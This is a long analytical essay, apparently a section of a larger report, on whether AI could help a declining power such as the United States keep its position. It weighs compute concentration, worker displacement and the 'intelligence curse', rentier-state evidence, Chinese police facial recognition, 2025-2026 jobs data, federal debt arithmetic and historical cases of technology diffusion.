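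Yet by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, because Nvidia's official sales there had stopped. This supports David Sacks's case for selling chips to China, because Washington cannot threaten to cut off sales that have already stopped.

### Which came first?

In most layers of the supply chain, concentration came before governments took an interest in controlling AI. Amazon started its cloud business in 2006, and Nvidia and ASML already dominated their markets when the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and China did not require export licences for it until 2023. Some of these industries had state help, but for other reasons. Taiwan's government provided about half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987 because it wanted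 a chip industry, and American national laboratories did some of the early research behind EUV machines.

This order of events weakens the idea that a declining power concentrated compute to keep control of AI. Washington used a few companies that could already deny chips to others, as a rising power could have done. Its control would also weaken if, for example, developers learned to train good models on ordinary chips. Companies can also use concentration against the state. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a company the means and the motive to gain political power. A government that relies on five companies for compute cannot easily punish any of them.

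If governments had concentrated computing power on purpose, they would probably protect the dominant companies from competition and be able to rebuild their control after a change in technology. There is some evidence that policy has affected the split between countries, since China's share of compute fell while the American controls were in force. But the American government has also subsidised Intel, which competes with TSMC. If Intel succeeds, more companies will make advanced chips, and more of them will be subject to American law.

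## Does replacing workers with AI make citizens easier to ignore?

A company that replaces an employee with software saves a salary. A state's gain is less obvious, but the claim that declining powers build AI to hold on to their position depends on there being one. Some AI safety researchers suggest that the gain is more about power than money. A government that got its income, labour and soldiers from machines would have less reason to give citizens what they want, and could put more of the country's wealth into competing with its rivals.

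### Why states have needed their people

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers needed taxes and recruits from their subjects to fight wars. Subjects could hide their money or refuse to serve, so rulers bargained with them, and over centuries the bargains produced parliaments, courts and public services. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers for the war in Vietnam.

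Governments have not extended voting rights and schooling only because they needed people's work. New Zealand let women vote in 1893, in peacetime. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience, because they feared the people more than they needed their skills. The distinction matters for AI because software that does people's jobs reduces a government's need for them, while software that watches crowds also gives it less reason to fear them.

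Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, argue that AI could do both. Their argument has five steps:

1. States and companies look after people partly because they profit from their work, and partly because people can vote them out, strike or revolt.
2. AI learns to do most of that work more cheaply.
3. Income goes to the owners of AI, chips, land and energy, and governments collect their taxes from those owners.
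4. Spending on schools, health and wages no longer brings the state or the company a return.
5. States that keep spending on people fall behind states that don't, so the spending shrinks, and people without an income have little power to object.

Drago and Laine imagine a chief executive who bought laptops for her analysts in the 2000s. The laptops made the analysts more productive but could not do their jobs. In 2030 she can buy an AI system that does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 per cent. They expect companies to stop hiring juniors first, wait for a recession or a bad quarter to announce layoffs, and then automate upwards until only senior executives remain. They answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no reason to pay for schools.

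Drago and Laine also cite research on how weapons changed who held power. Bronze was scarce, so power went to the small elite of charioteers who could fight with it. Iron could arm whole armies of ordinary men, and inequality fell. They fear that AI will concentrate power as bronze did.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss that nobody has to intend. People influence a country openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also influence it because its institutions need their work. A government that recruits its police from the population is limited in how much it can harm that population, and officers can refuse an order. If ministries, banks and armies replace people with AI for reasons such as cost and speed, the influence that comes from being needed disappears, even if elections continue. Laws that AI systems write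 and interpret could also become too complicated for people to use.

Drago and Laine worry mainly about the people who would own the AI. Kulveit and colleagues think even those people might lose control, because the systems would act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. In that case, if a government automated to keep its country's position, its own officials would lose power too.

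In both accounts, rivalry between states speeds the process up. In Tilly's history, war strengthened ordinary people because rulers needed them to fight. If machines can do the fighting and the work, the same rivalry weakens ordinary people. This is the closest link between the argument about citizens and the account of a declining power, because a leading state that is losing ground has a strong reason to automate quickly, although a rising power has the same reason.

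All of this depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Another objection is that rich democracies already spend heavily on people who no longer work. American retirees pay little tax on wages and do not serve in the army, yet Social Security, the state pension, is the federal government's largest programme. They keep it because they vote in large numbers, and because younger workers expect to retire too. But *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that votes may protect people less if AI changes a country much faster than elections are held.

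### Oil states as a test

Drago and Laine base their forecast on rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing what their citizens produce. Many of these states have treated their people badly, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. A ruler funded this way needs pipelines, ports and guards, but gains little from building schools.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much outcomes can vary among resource-rich autocracies. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference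 to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion in Dhofar province until the mid-1970s, which gave him good reason to win support with public services.

Another of Drago and Laine's examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weaker. It is one of the poorest countries in the world despite having minerals worth over $24 trillion. But those minerals are still in the ground and earn nobody an income, and the World Bank blames the country's poverty on conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

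Norway discovered its oil in 1969, after more than sixty years of stable democracy. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. By that standard the United States looks more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea. But oil did not replace Norwegian workers. About 70 per cent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its offices and army. Norway shows that a democracy can share out a windfall, but it is harder for a state to serve people it no longer needs.

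Other researchers dispute that there is a curse. A weak state may depend on oil because little else succeeds there, so comparing countries at one moment can make oil appear to have caused problems that existed before it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries between 1800 and 2006. Countries that came to rely more on resources did not become more authoritarian, and some estimates suggested that they became less so. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies kept most of the oil money until the 1970s. They found that oil did hinder democracy once governments took that money for themselves. In 2016, Tomas Havranek and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of how resources affect economic growth. About 40 per cent reported harm, 40 per cent no effect and 20 per cent a benefit.

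If Andersen and Ross's reply is right, the American government will have little chance to live off AI unless it taxes AI companies heavily or owns part of them, because private companies receive most of the income from American AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a state's revenue comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of Congo's. Norway and Congo have similar figures and opposite outcomes, so the measure shows how exposed a country is but is little help in predicting how its government will behave.

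The comparison with oil could also understate the danger. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and they need people to pump and guard it. AI keeps improving and could replace guards as well as other workers.

### How output can grow while workers' share shrinks

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent in the United States and note that it has been stable for over a century. A simple model shows how AI could lower the labour share while making the country richer.

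Suppose an economy has ten tasks, and each earns a tenth of all income. Machines do a fraction a of the tasks and people do the rest. If m is the amount of machine work on each machine task and h the amount of human work on each human task, then

output = m^a × h^(1 − a).

Suppose there are 80 units of machine work and 60 units of human work. At first machines do four tasks, with 20 units on each, and people do six, with 10 units on each. Then machines take over one of the people's tasks, and the people who did it move to the other five. Later the number of machines doubles.

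| | At first | One more task automated | Twice as many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by people | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine work per machine task | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| Human work per human task | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Output | 13.2 | 13.9 | 19.6 |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Total wages | 7.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 |

Automating the task raises output by 5 per cent but cuts total wages by about an eighth. Once there are twice as many machines, wages are 24 per cent higher than before automation, although the labour share is still only 50 per cent. A falling labour share therefore does not always make workers poorer, and a government in the situation shown in the last column would still have good reason to want a healthy, educated workforce.

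In the model, every task earns a fixed tenth of income. In practice, a hospital whose paperwork became free would still have to pay its nurses, and their wages would make up more of its costs. The labour share could then rise until machines were able to do the nursing too. New kinds of work can also raise the labour share, as they have after past waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think this time may be different because AI could do the new work as well. Drago and Laine cite modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, automation levels off, and wages first fall sharply and then recover. The main disagreement is about whether people will keep some tasks that machines cannot do as cheaply.

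How owners and workers divide the gains from AI can also vary between countries. Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that the same technology could raise wages and shorten hours in a country with strong unions and competition policy, but reduce workers' share of national income in a country without them.

### Ageing countries buy more robots

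Companies may also automate because they cannot find enough workers. *Demographics and Automation* (2022), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014 and found that companies installed more industrial robots where the workforce aged faster. It measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of ten percentage points in this ratio went with about 0.9 extra robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 per cent of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

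Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is that middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so robots become worth buying when such people are scarce. This suggests that ageing countries automate to make up for missing workers, and that the remaining workers may have more bargaining power than before. China's AI plans, which treat its ageing population as an urgent problem, fit this pattern. But they also found that in ageing countries the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, fell in the industries best suited to automation. So even a country that automates because it lacks workers can end up paying the remaining ones a smaller share of its income.

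The finding may not apply to AI in offices. Robots replaced middle-aged factory workers, but the first Americans whose job prospects AI has hurt seem to be young office workers.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Fear of revolt helped to make Oman's ruler generous, but Drago and Laine doubt that it will restrain governments with advanced AI, because they could spot a rebellion early. The best evidence on this comes from China, where Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied how police forces used facial recognition (*AI-tocracy*, 2023).

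They combined three sets of records: 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, nearly 3 million government purchases, and the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies registered. This let them compare prefectures, the districts that make up Chinese provinces, from one quarter to the next.

Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation, here about 18 events in a quarter) was followed by a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in police AI contracts in the next quarter. Some prefectures might have bought more anyway, for instance because they were getting richer, so the economists used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but does not depend on police plans. When they counted only the unrest that local weather predicted on days of unrest elsewhere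 in China, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, which made it harder to find out whether the purchases worked. The economists therefore tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI together with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. AI that schools, hospitals and state banks had bought made no clear difference, and neither did cameras alone. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects better government in places with police AI. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, however, and the data fit a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

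Police forces also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI and gave a larger share of the new jobs to desk staff. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of change because a government with fewer patrol officers depends less on officers' willingness to obey.

Companies gained as well. After winning a police contract in a time of high unrest, they released more software, around half of the increase was for commercial customers, and their chance of starting to export tripled. Companies that won contracts from other agencies in similar places gained less, but part of the difference came from the size of the companies and contracts. After allowing for size, the advantage of a police contract was about four products over two years, and in one version of the test it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even so, the study shows how companies can benefit from repression, which gives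 them little reason to oppose it.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They studied a country that already restricted protest, so their results cannot show what facial recognition would do in a democracy. They also measured unrest, not how officials treated residents afterwards, so they did not test whether officials treat people worse once they fear them less, as the argument about citizens requires. Suppressing protest may even deprive Beijing of useful information, because some scholars think reports of local unrest help it learn what its local officials are doing.

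### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed evidence on American jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for roughly one in six workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, employment among people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with other jobs for that age group. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

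The 19 per cent is the gap between young workers' employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the fall in exposed jobs. Suppose both groups started with 100 workers and the other jobs grew to 110. The exposed jobs would then number about 89, a loss of 11. The gap has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025.

Critics offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed remote work or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The timing fits more than one explanation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022, but central banks in both countries had been raising interest rates for months before ChatGPT appeared that November. Comparing occupations is more useful.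 Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, shows that young home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, have gained more jobs than their older colleagues. A general hiring freeze should have hurt them too, though a freeze mostly among software companies could still explain part of the gap.

Experiments show why beginners might be the first to suffer. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent and helped the least experienced most. An employer could respond by hiring more beginners or by handling the same calls with fewer people. The payroll records for customer service suggest that employers have mostly done the latter.

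Layoffs give a smaller figure. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The count misses jobs lost when companies stop hiring or do not replace people who leave. It may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway, or made to pay for data centres. Goldman's model, which is meant to capture the wider effect, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

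The monthly numbers also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than its normal trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

U.S. unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026). That is low by the standards of the past fifty years, but the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The country also lost 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman report from August that described the effects of AI as "limited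 to a narrow set of industries and workers", and a memo from October that described them as spreading to finance, telecoms and office administration.

The calm may not last through a recession. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Drago and Laine predicted much the same in April 2025, along with the fall in entry-level hiring. The early steps they predicted have held up fairly well, but those steps also require the least capable AI.

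### How much displacement the argument needs

If one worker in 11 permanently lost work to AI, the other ten would still be working and paying taxes. The job losses would be worse than a severe recession for the people affected, but the government would still need workers. It could stop needing them only if AI did most jobs, including most of the new ones. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, and the same chance that it would have automated every occupation by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same but the answers are almost seventy years apart, so such forecasts are a poor guide to timing.

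AI could change police forces and armies sooner than it changes the economy. Chinese police forces were already hiring fewer officers after buying AI in the 2010s, and the Pentagon plans to buy more unmanned vehicles, though it still has about 1.3 million people on active duty. A government might therefore stop fearing its citizens before it stops needing their work. It would keep paying for schools and hospitals because it would still want productive workers, but it could ignore their protests. That would look more like present-day China than like Equatorial Guinea, and there would be no mass unemployment to serve as a warning.

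American voters can still make politicians pay attention to AI. In 2026 Sanders and Trump both promised the public a share in AI companies, and investors worried that the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. If Drago and Laine are right, this influence will weaken as AI takes over more work, so people have the best chance of securing a share of the income while employers and governments still need them. Norway, for example, had democratic institutions before its oil money arrived.

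## Could AI restore a declining power's finances and position?

The last of the six claims is that the strategy can work. For the United States, success could mean faster growth that makes the federal debt affordable again, or a lead in AI that keeps the country ahead of China. These outcomes need separate evidence, because a country can grow enough to manage its debt and still fall behind a rival that grows faster.

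Fortune reports that in February 2026 Elon Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that only AI and robots could solve the US national debt, and that without them the country was "1,000% going to go bankrupt". He said he had pushed for spending cuts while working for Trump partly to buy time until the technology was ready. Musk sells both AI and robots, so he gains if people believe him. He also exaggerates the danger of bankruptcy, because the United States borrows in its own currency and could create dollars to pay its creditors, though this would cause inflation. But interest on the debt, about $1 trillion a year, is a real problem.

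Ruchir Sharma, chair of the investment firm Rockefeller International, is more worried than hopeful. According to Fortune, he wrote in October 2025 that investors saw AI as a "magic fix" for debt, inflation and a shortage of workers, and that America had become "one big bet on AI". He thought the bond market was making the same bet, since investors were demanding sharply higher interest from Japan, France and Britain, although all three had smaller deficits than the United States.

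Investors have since begun to demand higher interest from the US government too. By October 2026 long-term American interest rates were at their highest in 24 years, according to Ma's *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* (2026). One reason was that technology companies were borrowing heavily for AI and competing with the Treasury for lenders' money. In this way, the AI boom has so far made the government's debt more expensive.

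### The arithmetic of debt

Economists usually compare a government's debt with GDP, because a larger economy can support a larger debt. Let r be the average interest rate on the debt and g the growth of GDP in dollars, including inflation. The primary deficit is what the government borrows each year for everything except interest, as a share of GDP. Then

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit.

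Suppose a government owes 100 per cent of GDP and runs a primary deficit of 3 per cent. If it pays 3.5 per cent interest and the economy grows by 4 per cent, its debt-to-GDP ratio after one year is 100 × 1.035 / 1.04 + 3, or about 102.5 per cent. The table shows what happens over 30 years at these and other rates.

| Interest rate | Growth | Debt after 30 years, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 4% | 171% |
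| 3.5% | 5% | 139% |
| 4.5% | 5% | 171% |
| 4.5% | 10% | 69% |

An extra percentage point of growth takes 32 points off the debt-to-GDP ratio, but the gain disappears if the interest rate also rises by a point. That is a realistic worry, because companies with better prospects borrow more, which pushes rates up. The example is too pessimistic in one way, because it keeps the primary deficit fixed when the extra tax revenue from growth should shrink it.

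The last row is close to what Musk has in mind. An economy growing by 10 per cent a year could reduce its debt without cutting spending, if interest rates did not rise with growth. No rich country has kept up close to that pace for 30 years.

Musk also expects AI and robots to produce so much that prices fall, which would undermine his remedy. If output grew by 6 per cent while prices fell by 3 per cent, GDP in dollars would grow by less than 3 per cent, slower than in any row of the table. New bonds would probably pay less interest, but the government would still owe the original rates on its existing bonds.

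The formula also gives the growth needed to hold the ratio at 100 per cent. CBO puts the primary deficit at 2.6 per cent of GDP in 2026, so with interest at 4 to 5 per cent, growth would have to be about 6.8 to 7.8 per cent. Ma reports that Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, estimated 7 to 8 per cent, or 5 to 6 per cent after inflation, when a Federal Reserve official asked him on stage in October 2026. The economy was then growing by 2.2 per cent after inflation.

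Others say slower growth would be enough. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, says 3 per cent after inflation, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, says 3.5 to 4 per cent. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) gives 3.3 per cent, compared with the 1.8 per cent that CBO projects. Swagel's figure is probably higher because he assumed higher interest rates and did the sum in his head, without working out how growth would shrink the deficit.

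Even the lower figures would be hard to reach. The committee, which campaigns for smaller deficits, points out that the American economy has grown by 3 per cent or more in only four of the last 20 years, and never in two years running. With the workforce growing slowly, nearly all the extra growth would have to come from total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital), which would have to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year for a decade. The post-war record for a decade is 1.9 per cent a year, from 1959 to 1968.

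### What AI could do for the budget

In its projections, CBO cautiously assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Swagel says the next forecast will show stronger growth because of AI, but not enough to stabilise the debt.

The Budget Lab at Yale University was more optimistic in May 2026, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). It assumed that output per worker would grow by 2.5 per cent a year for five years, up from 1.8 per cent over the last decade. If everyone who lost a job found another, the debt would be about 100 per cent of GDP in 2035 instead of 118 per cent. If AI pushed many people out of work permanently, the debt would be 108 per cent if the government paid each displaced worker $5,500 a year, and 112 per cent if it paid about $42,000, the average value of retirement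 benefits.

The figures do not really support the headline of Angelo's *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (2026), which adds that this will happen only if Washington abandons displaced workers. Raising the $5,500 payment to these workers almost eightfold adds only four points to the debt, so by rough arithmetic the original payment accounts for less than one of the eight points between 100 and 108 per cent of GDP. Most of the difference comes from having fewer people at work. Without the payment, debt would still be about 107 per cent of GDP, so the government would save much more by keeping these workers employed than by giving them nothing.

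The most detailed long-range estimates come from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The paper starts from the Congressional Budget Office's 30-year projection, in which debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent, and adds more growth from AI in several scenarios.

| What AI does | Debt after 30 years, share of GDP |
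|---|---|
| No more than CBO assumes | 175% |
| Productivity grows 0.5 points a year faster, and all incomes rise in proportion | 136% |
| Productivity grows 0.5 points faster, and only the richest fifth gain | 126% |
| Productivity grows 1 point faster, 6 per cent of workers lose their jobs for good, and the gains go to rich owners of capital | 126% |
| As above, but the richest fifth receive the gains as both wages and capital income | 81% |

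Debt is lower if the rich get the gains, because the richest fifth of households pay 25.9 per cent of their income in federal tax, while the average household pays 20.6 per cent. But capital income is taxed less, at a rate that Dynan and colleagues put at 15 per cent. They assume a tax of about 10 per cent on the return on new investments that only just cover their costs, and 28 per cent on larger profits and the return on existing assets. They average the two to get 19 per cent, then subtract 4 points for tax evasion. At the 15 per cent rate, twice as much extra growth does not reduce the debt any more.

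Replacing workers may not make the strategy pay, because the government loses much of the tax it would have collected on the salaries that companies save. According to a later Yale estimate, reported in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the government would collect $216 billion more in 2030 if AI raised growth to 3.3 per cent a year while workers' share of income fell. That is about a tenth of that year's expected deficit. Congress could collect more by taxing capital more heavily, though it cut taxes in 2017 and 2025.

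Another problem is that the savings come mostly from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the version where all incomes rise, this accounts for 30 of the 39 points that come off the debt, and extra tax for only two. People who have already retired get Social Security payments that rise with prices, not wages, so they would fall behind workers. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which includes defence, would drop from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056. But Congress has kept defence spending fairly steady relative to GDP for 30 years, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". The warning is especially relevant to a country that wants AI to hold on to its position, because it would have to let defence take a shrinking share of its income while competing with China.

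*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) found that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit from about 6 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent by 2036, saving $2.2 trillion in that year. The paper then added side effects that AI in particular might have. According to Bove's *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (2026), better medicine would mean 3 million more people of retirement age, 6 million fewer people would work, income would shift from wages to capital, and interest would cost about $60 billion more. An arms race in AI would add over $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

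Together these would offset between half and two-thirds of the saving, according to Pringle's *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (2026). CBO projects a deficit of $3.1 trillion in 2036, so about $2 trillion to $2.4 trillion would remain, or 4 to 5 per cent of GDP. That is below the 6.7 per cent CBO expects but above the average of the past 50 years.

Some of these side effects are very uncertain. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025), an earlier study of pensions and health care for the old, estimates that AI could raise the 2044 deficit by 1.63 per cent of GDP if it mainly prolongs lives, or lower it by 0.82 per cent of GDP if it mainly makes treatment cheaper. The ten-year estimate for the arms race may be too low. Trump has promised to raise the annual defence budget to $1.5 trillion, over $500 billion more than the United States spent in 2025, and one year of that increase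 would cost more than the ten-year estimate.

Higher interest rates could outweigh all of this. CBO told the Senate in September 2026 that debt would reach 222 per cent of GDP in 2056, instead of 175, if rates gradually rose to one point above its projection, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026). That increase of 47 points is more than the 39 points that an extra half point of productivity growth would save. The committee's Democrats, who wrote the release, have a political interest in alarming voters, but the numbers are CBO's. CBO had assumed an average rate of 4.1 per cent on ten-year government bonds in 2026, but on the day of the release the rate was 5.2 per cent.

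AI could therefore improve the federal budget considerably, but only the most generous of the estimates above shows the debt falling well below its present level. In 2023 CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* projected that the debt would reach 228 per cent of GDP in 2053 if productivity growth were half a percentage point lower than expected. A government that had postponed tax rises and spending cuts because it was counting on AI would then be in serious trouble.

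### Growth that rivals share

If AI makes every economy grow faster, it can ease America's debt without improving America's rank. At market exchange rates, China's economy is now about 65 per cent as large as America's. If both kept growing at their 2026 rates, 4.2 per cent for China and 2.1 per cent for the United States, China's would be 79 per cent as large after ten years at a constant exchange rate. If AI added a percentage point to growth in both countries, the figure would still be 79 per cent. If it added a point only in the United States, China would still catch up, but only to 72 per cent. To hold the ratio at 65 per cent, AI would have to double American growth and do nothing for China's.

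This calculation is simple, and China's growth may slow anyway as its workforce shrinks. But it shows why it matters more to a declining power who benefits most from AI than how large the benefit is.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains a lasting advantage from a major technology by spreading it through the whole economy, which he calls diffusion. The more common view is that the advantage goes to the country that invents a new industry and collects the profits before competitors appear. Ding thinks these profits are too small and brief to change the order of the great powers.

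His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve for decades and are useful in almost every industry. If a new technology raises output by 30 per cent wherever firms use it, a country that invents it but uses it in only a fifth of its economy gains 6 per cent, while a country that copies it some years later and uses it in three-fifths gains 18 per cent.

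New technologies spread slowly because firms have to change the way they work. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still drove less than 5 per cent of the machinery in American factories. Many early users replaced their steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came in the 1920s, after factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the work.

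Ding thinks the countries that spread a new technology through their economies fastest have what he calls skill infrastructure. They train many ordinary engineers, agree on common standards and keep universities and firms in close contact. A few brilliant laboratories are not enough. If he is right, a government that wants AI to preserve its position should care less about who has the best model this year and more about whether hospitals, builders and small manufacturers can use a good one.

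### Britain, Germany and the United States before 1914

Britain is the natural test, because it was the leading power and its inventors remained among the best in the world. Henry Bessemer and Sidney Gilchrist Thomas developed cheaper ways to make steel, William Perkin made the first successful synthetic dye, and Charles Parsons built the modern steam turbine. But other countries made more use of these inventions than Britain did. By 1913 the United States produced about four times as much steel as Britain and Germany more than twice as much, and German companies made over four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes.

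Germany is the harder case for the usual view. It dominated chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, and German scientists won far more of the early Nobel Prizes than Americans did. But the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, American output per person rose from about three-quarters of the British level in 1870 to slightly above it in 1913, while Germany's rose from under three-fifths to about three-quarters. Ding attributes the American success to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun factories to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Engineers from new colleges, many founded with the help of federal land grants, took the methods from one industry to another.

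Other explanations for America's rise also fit. The United States had a huge home market, cheap land, coal, iron and millions of immigrants. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry found in 1998 that American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, and that their lead was not much larger in 1913. On his figures, the United States overtook Britain mainly because people left farming for better-paid work and because services such as transport and trade became more productive. This weakens Ding's emphasis on machine tools, but it is less of a problem for his broader point, since it suggests that changes outside the most glamorous industries decided the race.

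Britain also tried to stay ahead through invention. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with Parsons's turbines and more heavy guns than any rival. It made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Germany began building its own dreadnoughts the following year. Britain kept its naval lead, but only by outspending Germany for years. A leading power can lose part of its existing advantage by introducing a weapon that makes older ones obsolete.

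### Computers in America, Japan and the Soviet Union

In the 1980s the United States feared losing its lead to Japan. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year government project to build computers that could reason. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence over the following decade. Its planners wanted a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Neither country's programme produced the thinking machines it promised, though DARPA's research on planning led to software that helped the army move supplies in the Gulf War.

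Japan had also overtaken the United States in chip sales. Fourteen American chip companies formed a research consortium called Sematech in 1987, and the government paid about half of its costs, or $100 million a year. By 1993 American companies were ahead again, and supporters credited Sematech. But American companies had also moved from memory chips to processors, while South Korean companies took memory sales from Japan. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1996 that Sematech's members had cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, so the consortium seems to have replaced some private research instead of adding to it.

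Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because its ordinary businesses used computers better. Japanese companies sold about half the world's chips in the late 1980s, but from the mid-1990s American output per hour grew about one percentage point a year faster than before, largely because shops, warehouses and banks had reorganised their work around computers. American universities also trained far more programmers. Japan suffered a financial crash and had an ageing population in the same years, so better use of computers probably explains only part of the American lead. Western Europe is a useful comparison because it bought the same computers and had no crash on that scale, but saw no similar surge in productivity.

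The Soviet Union is an example of a state that controlled a technology but could not spread it. Soviet engineers had built a working computer by 1951, one of the first in Europe. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the planned economy. Ministries did not want to share their data or give up their influence, and in 1970 the leadership refused to fund the full plan. By then the government had decided to copy IBM's machines, which sidelined its own designers.

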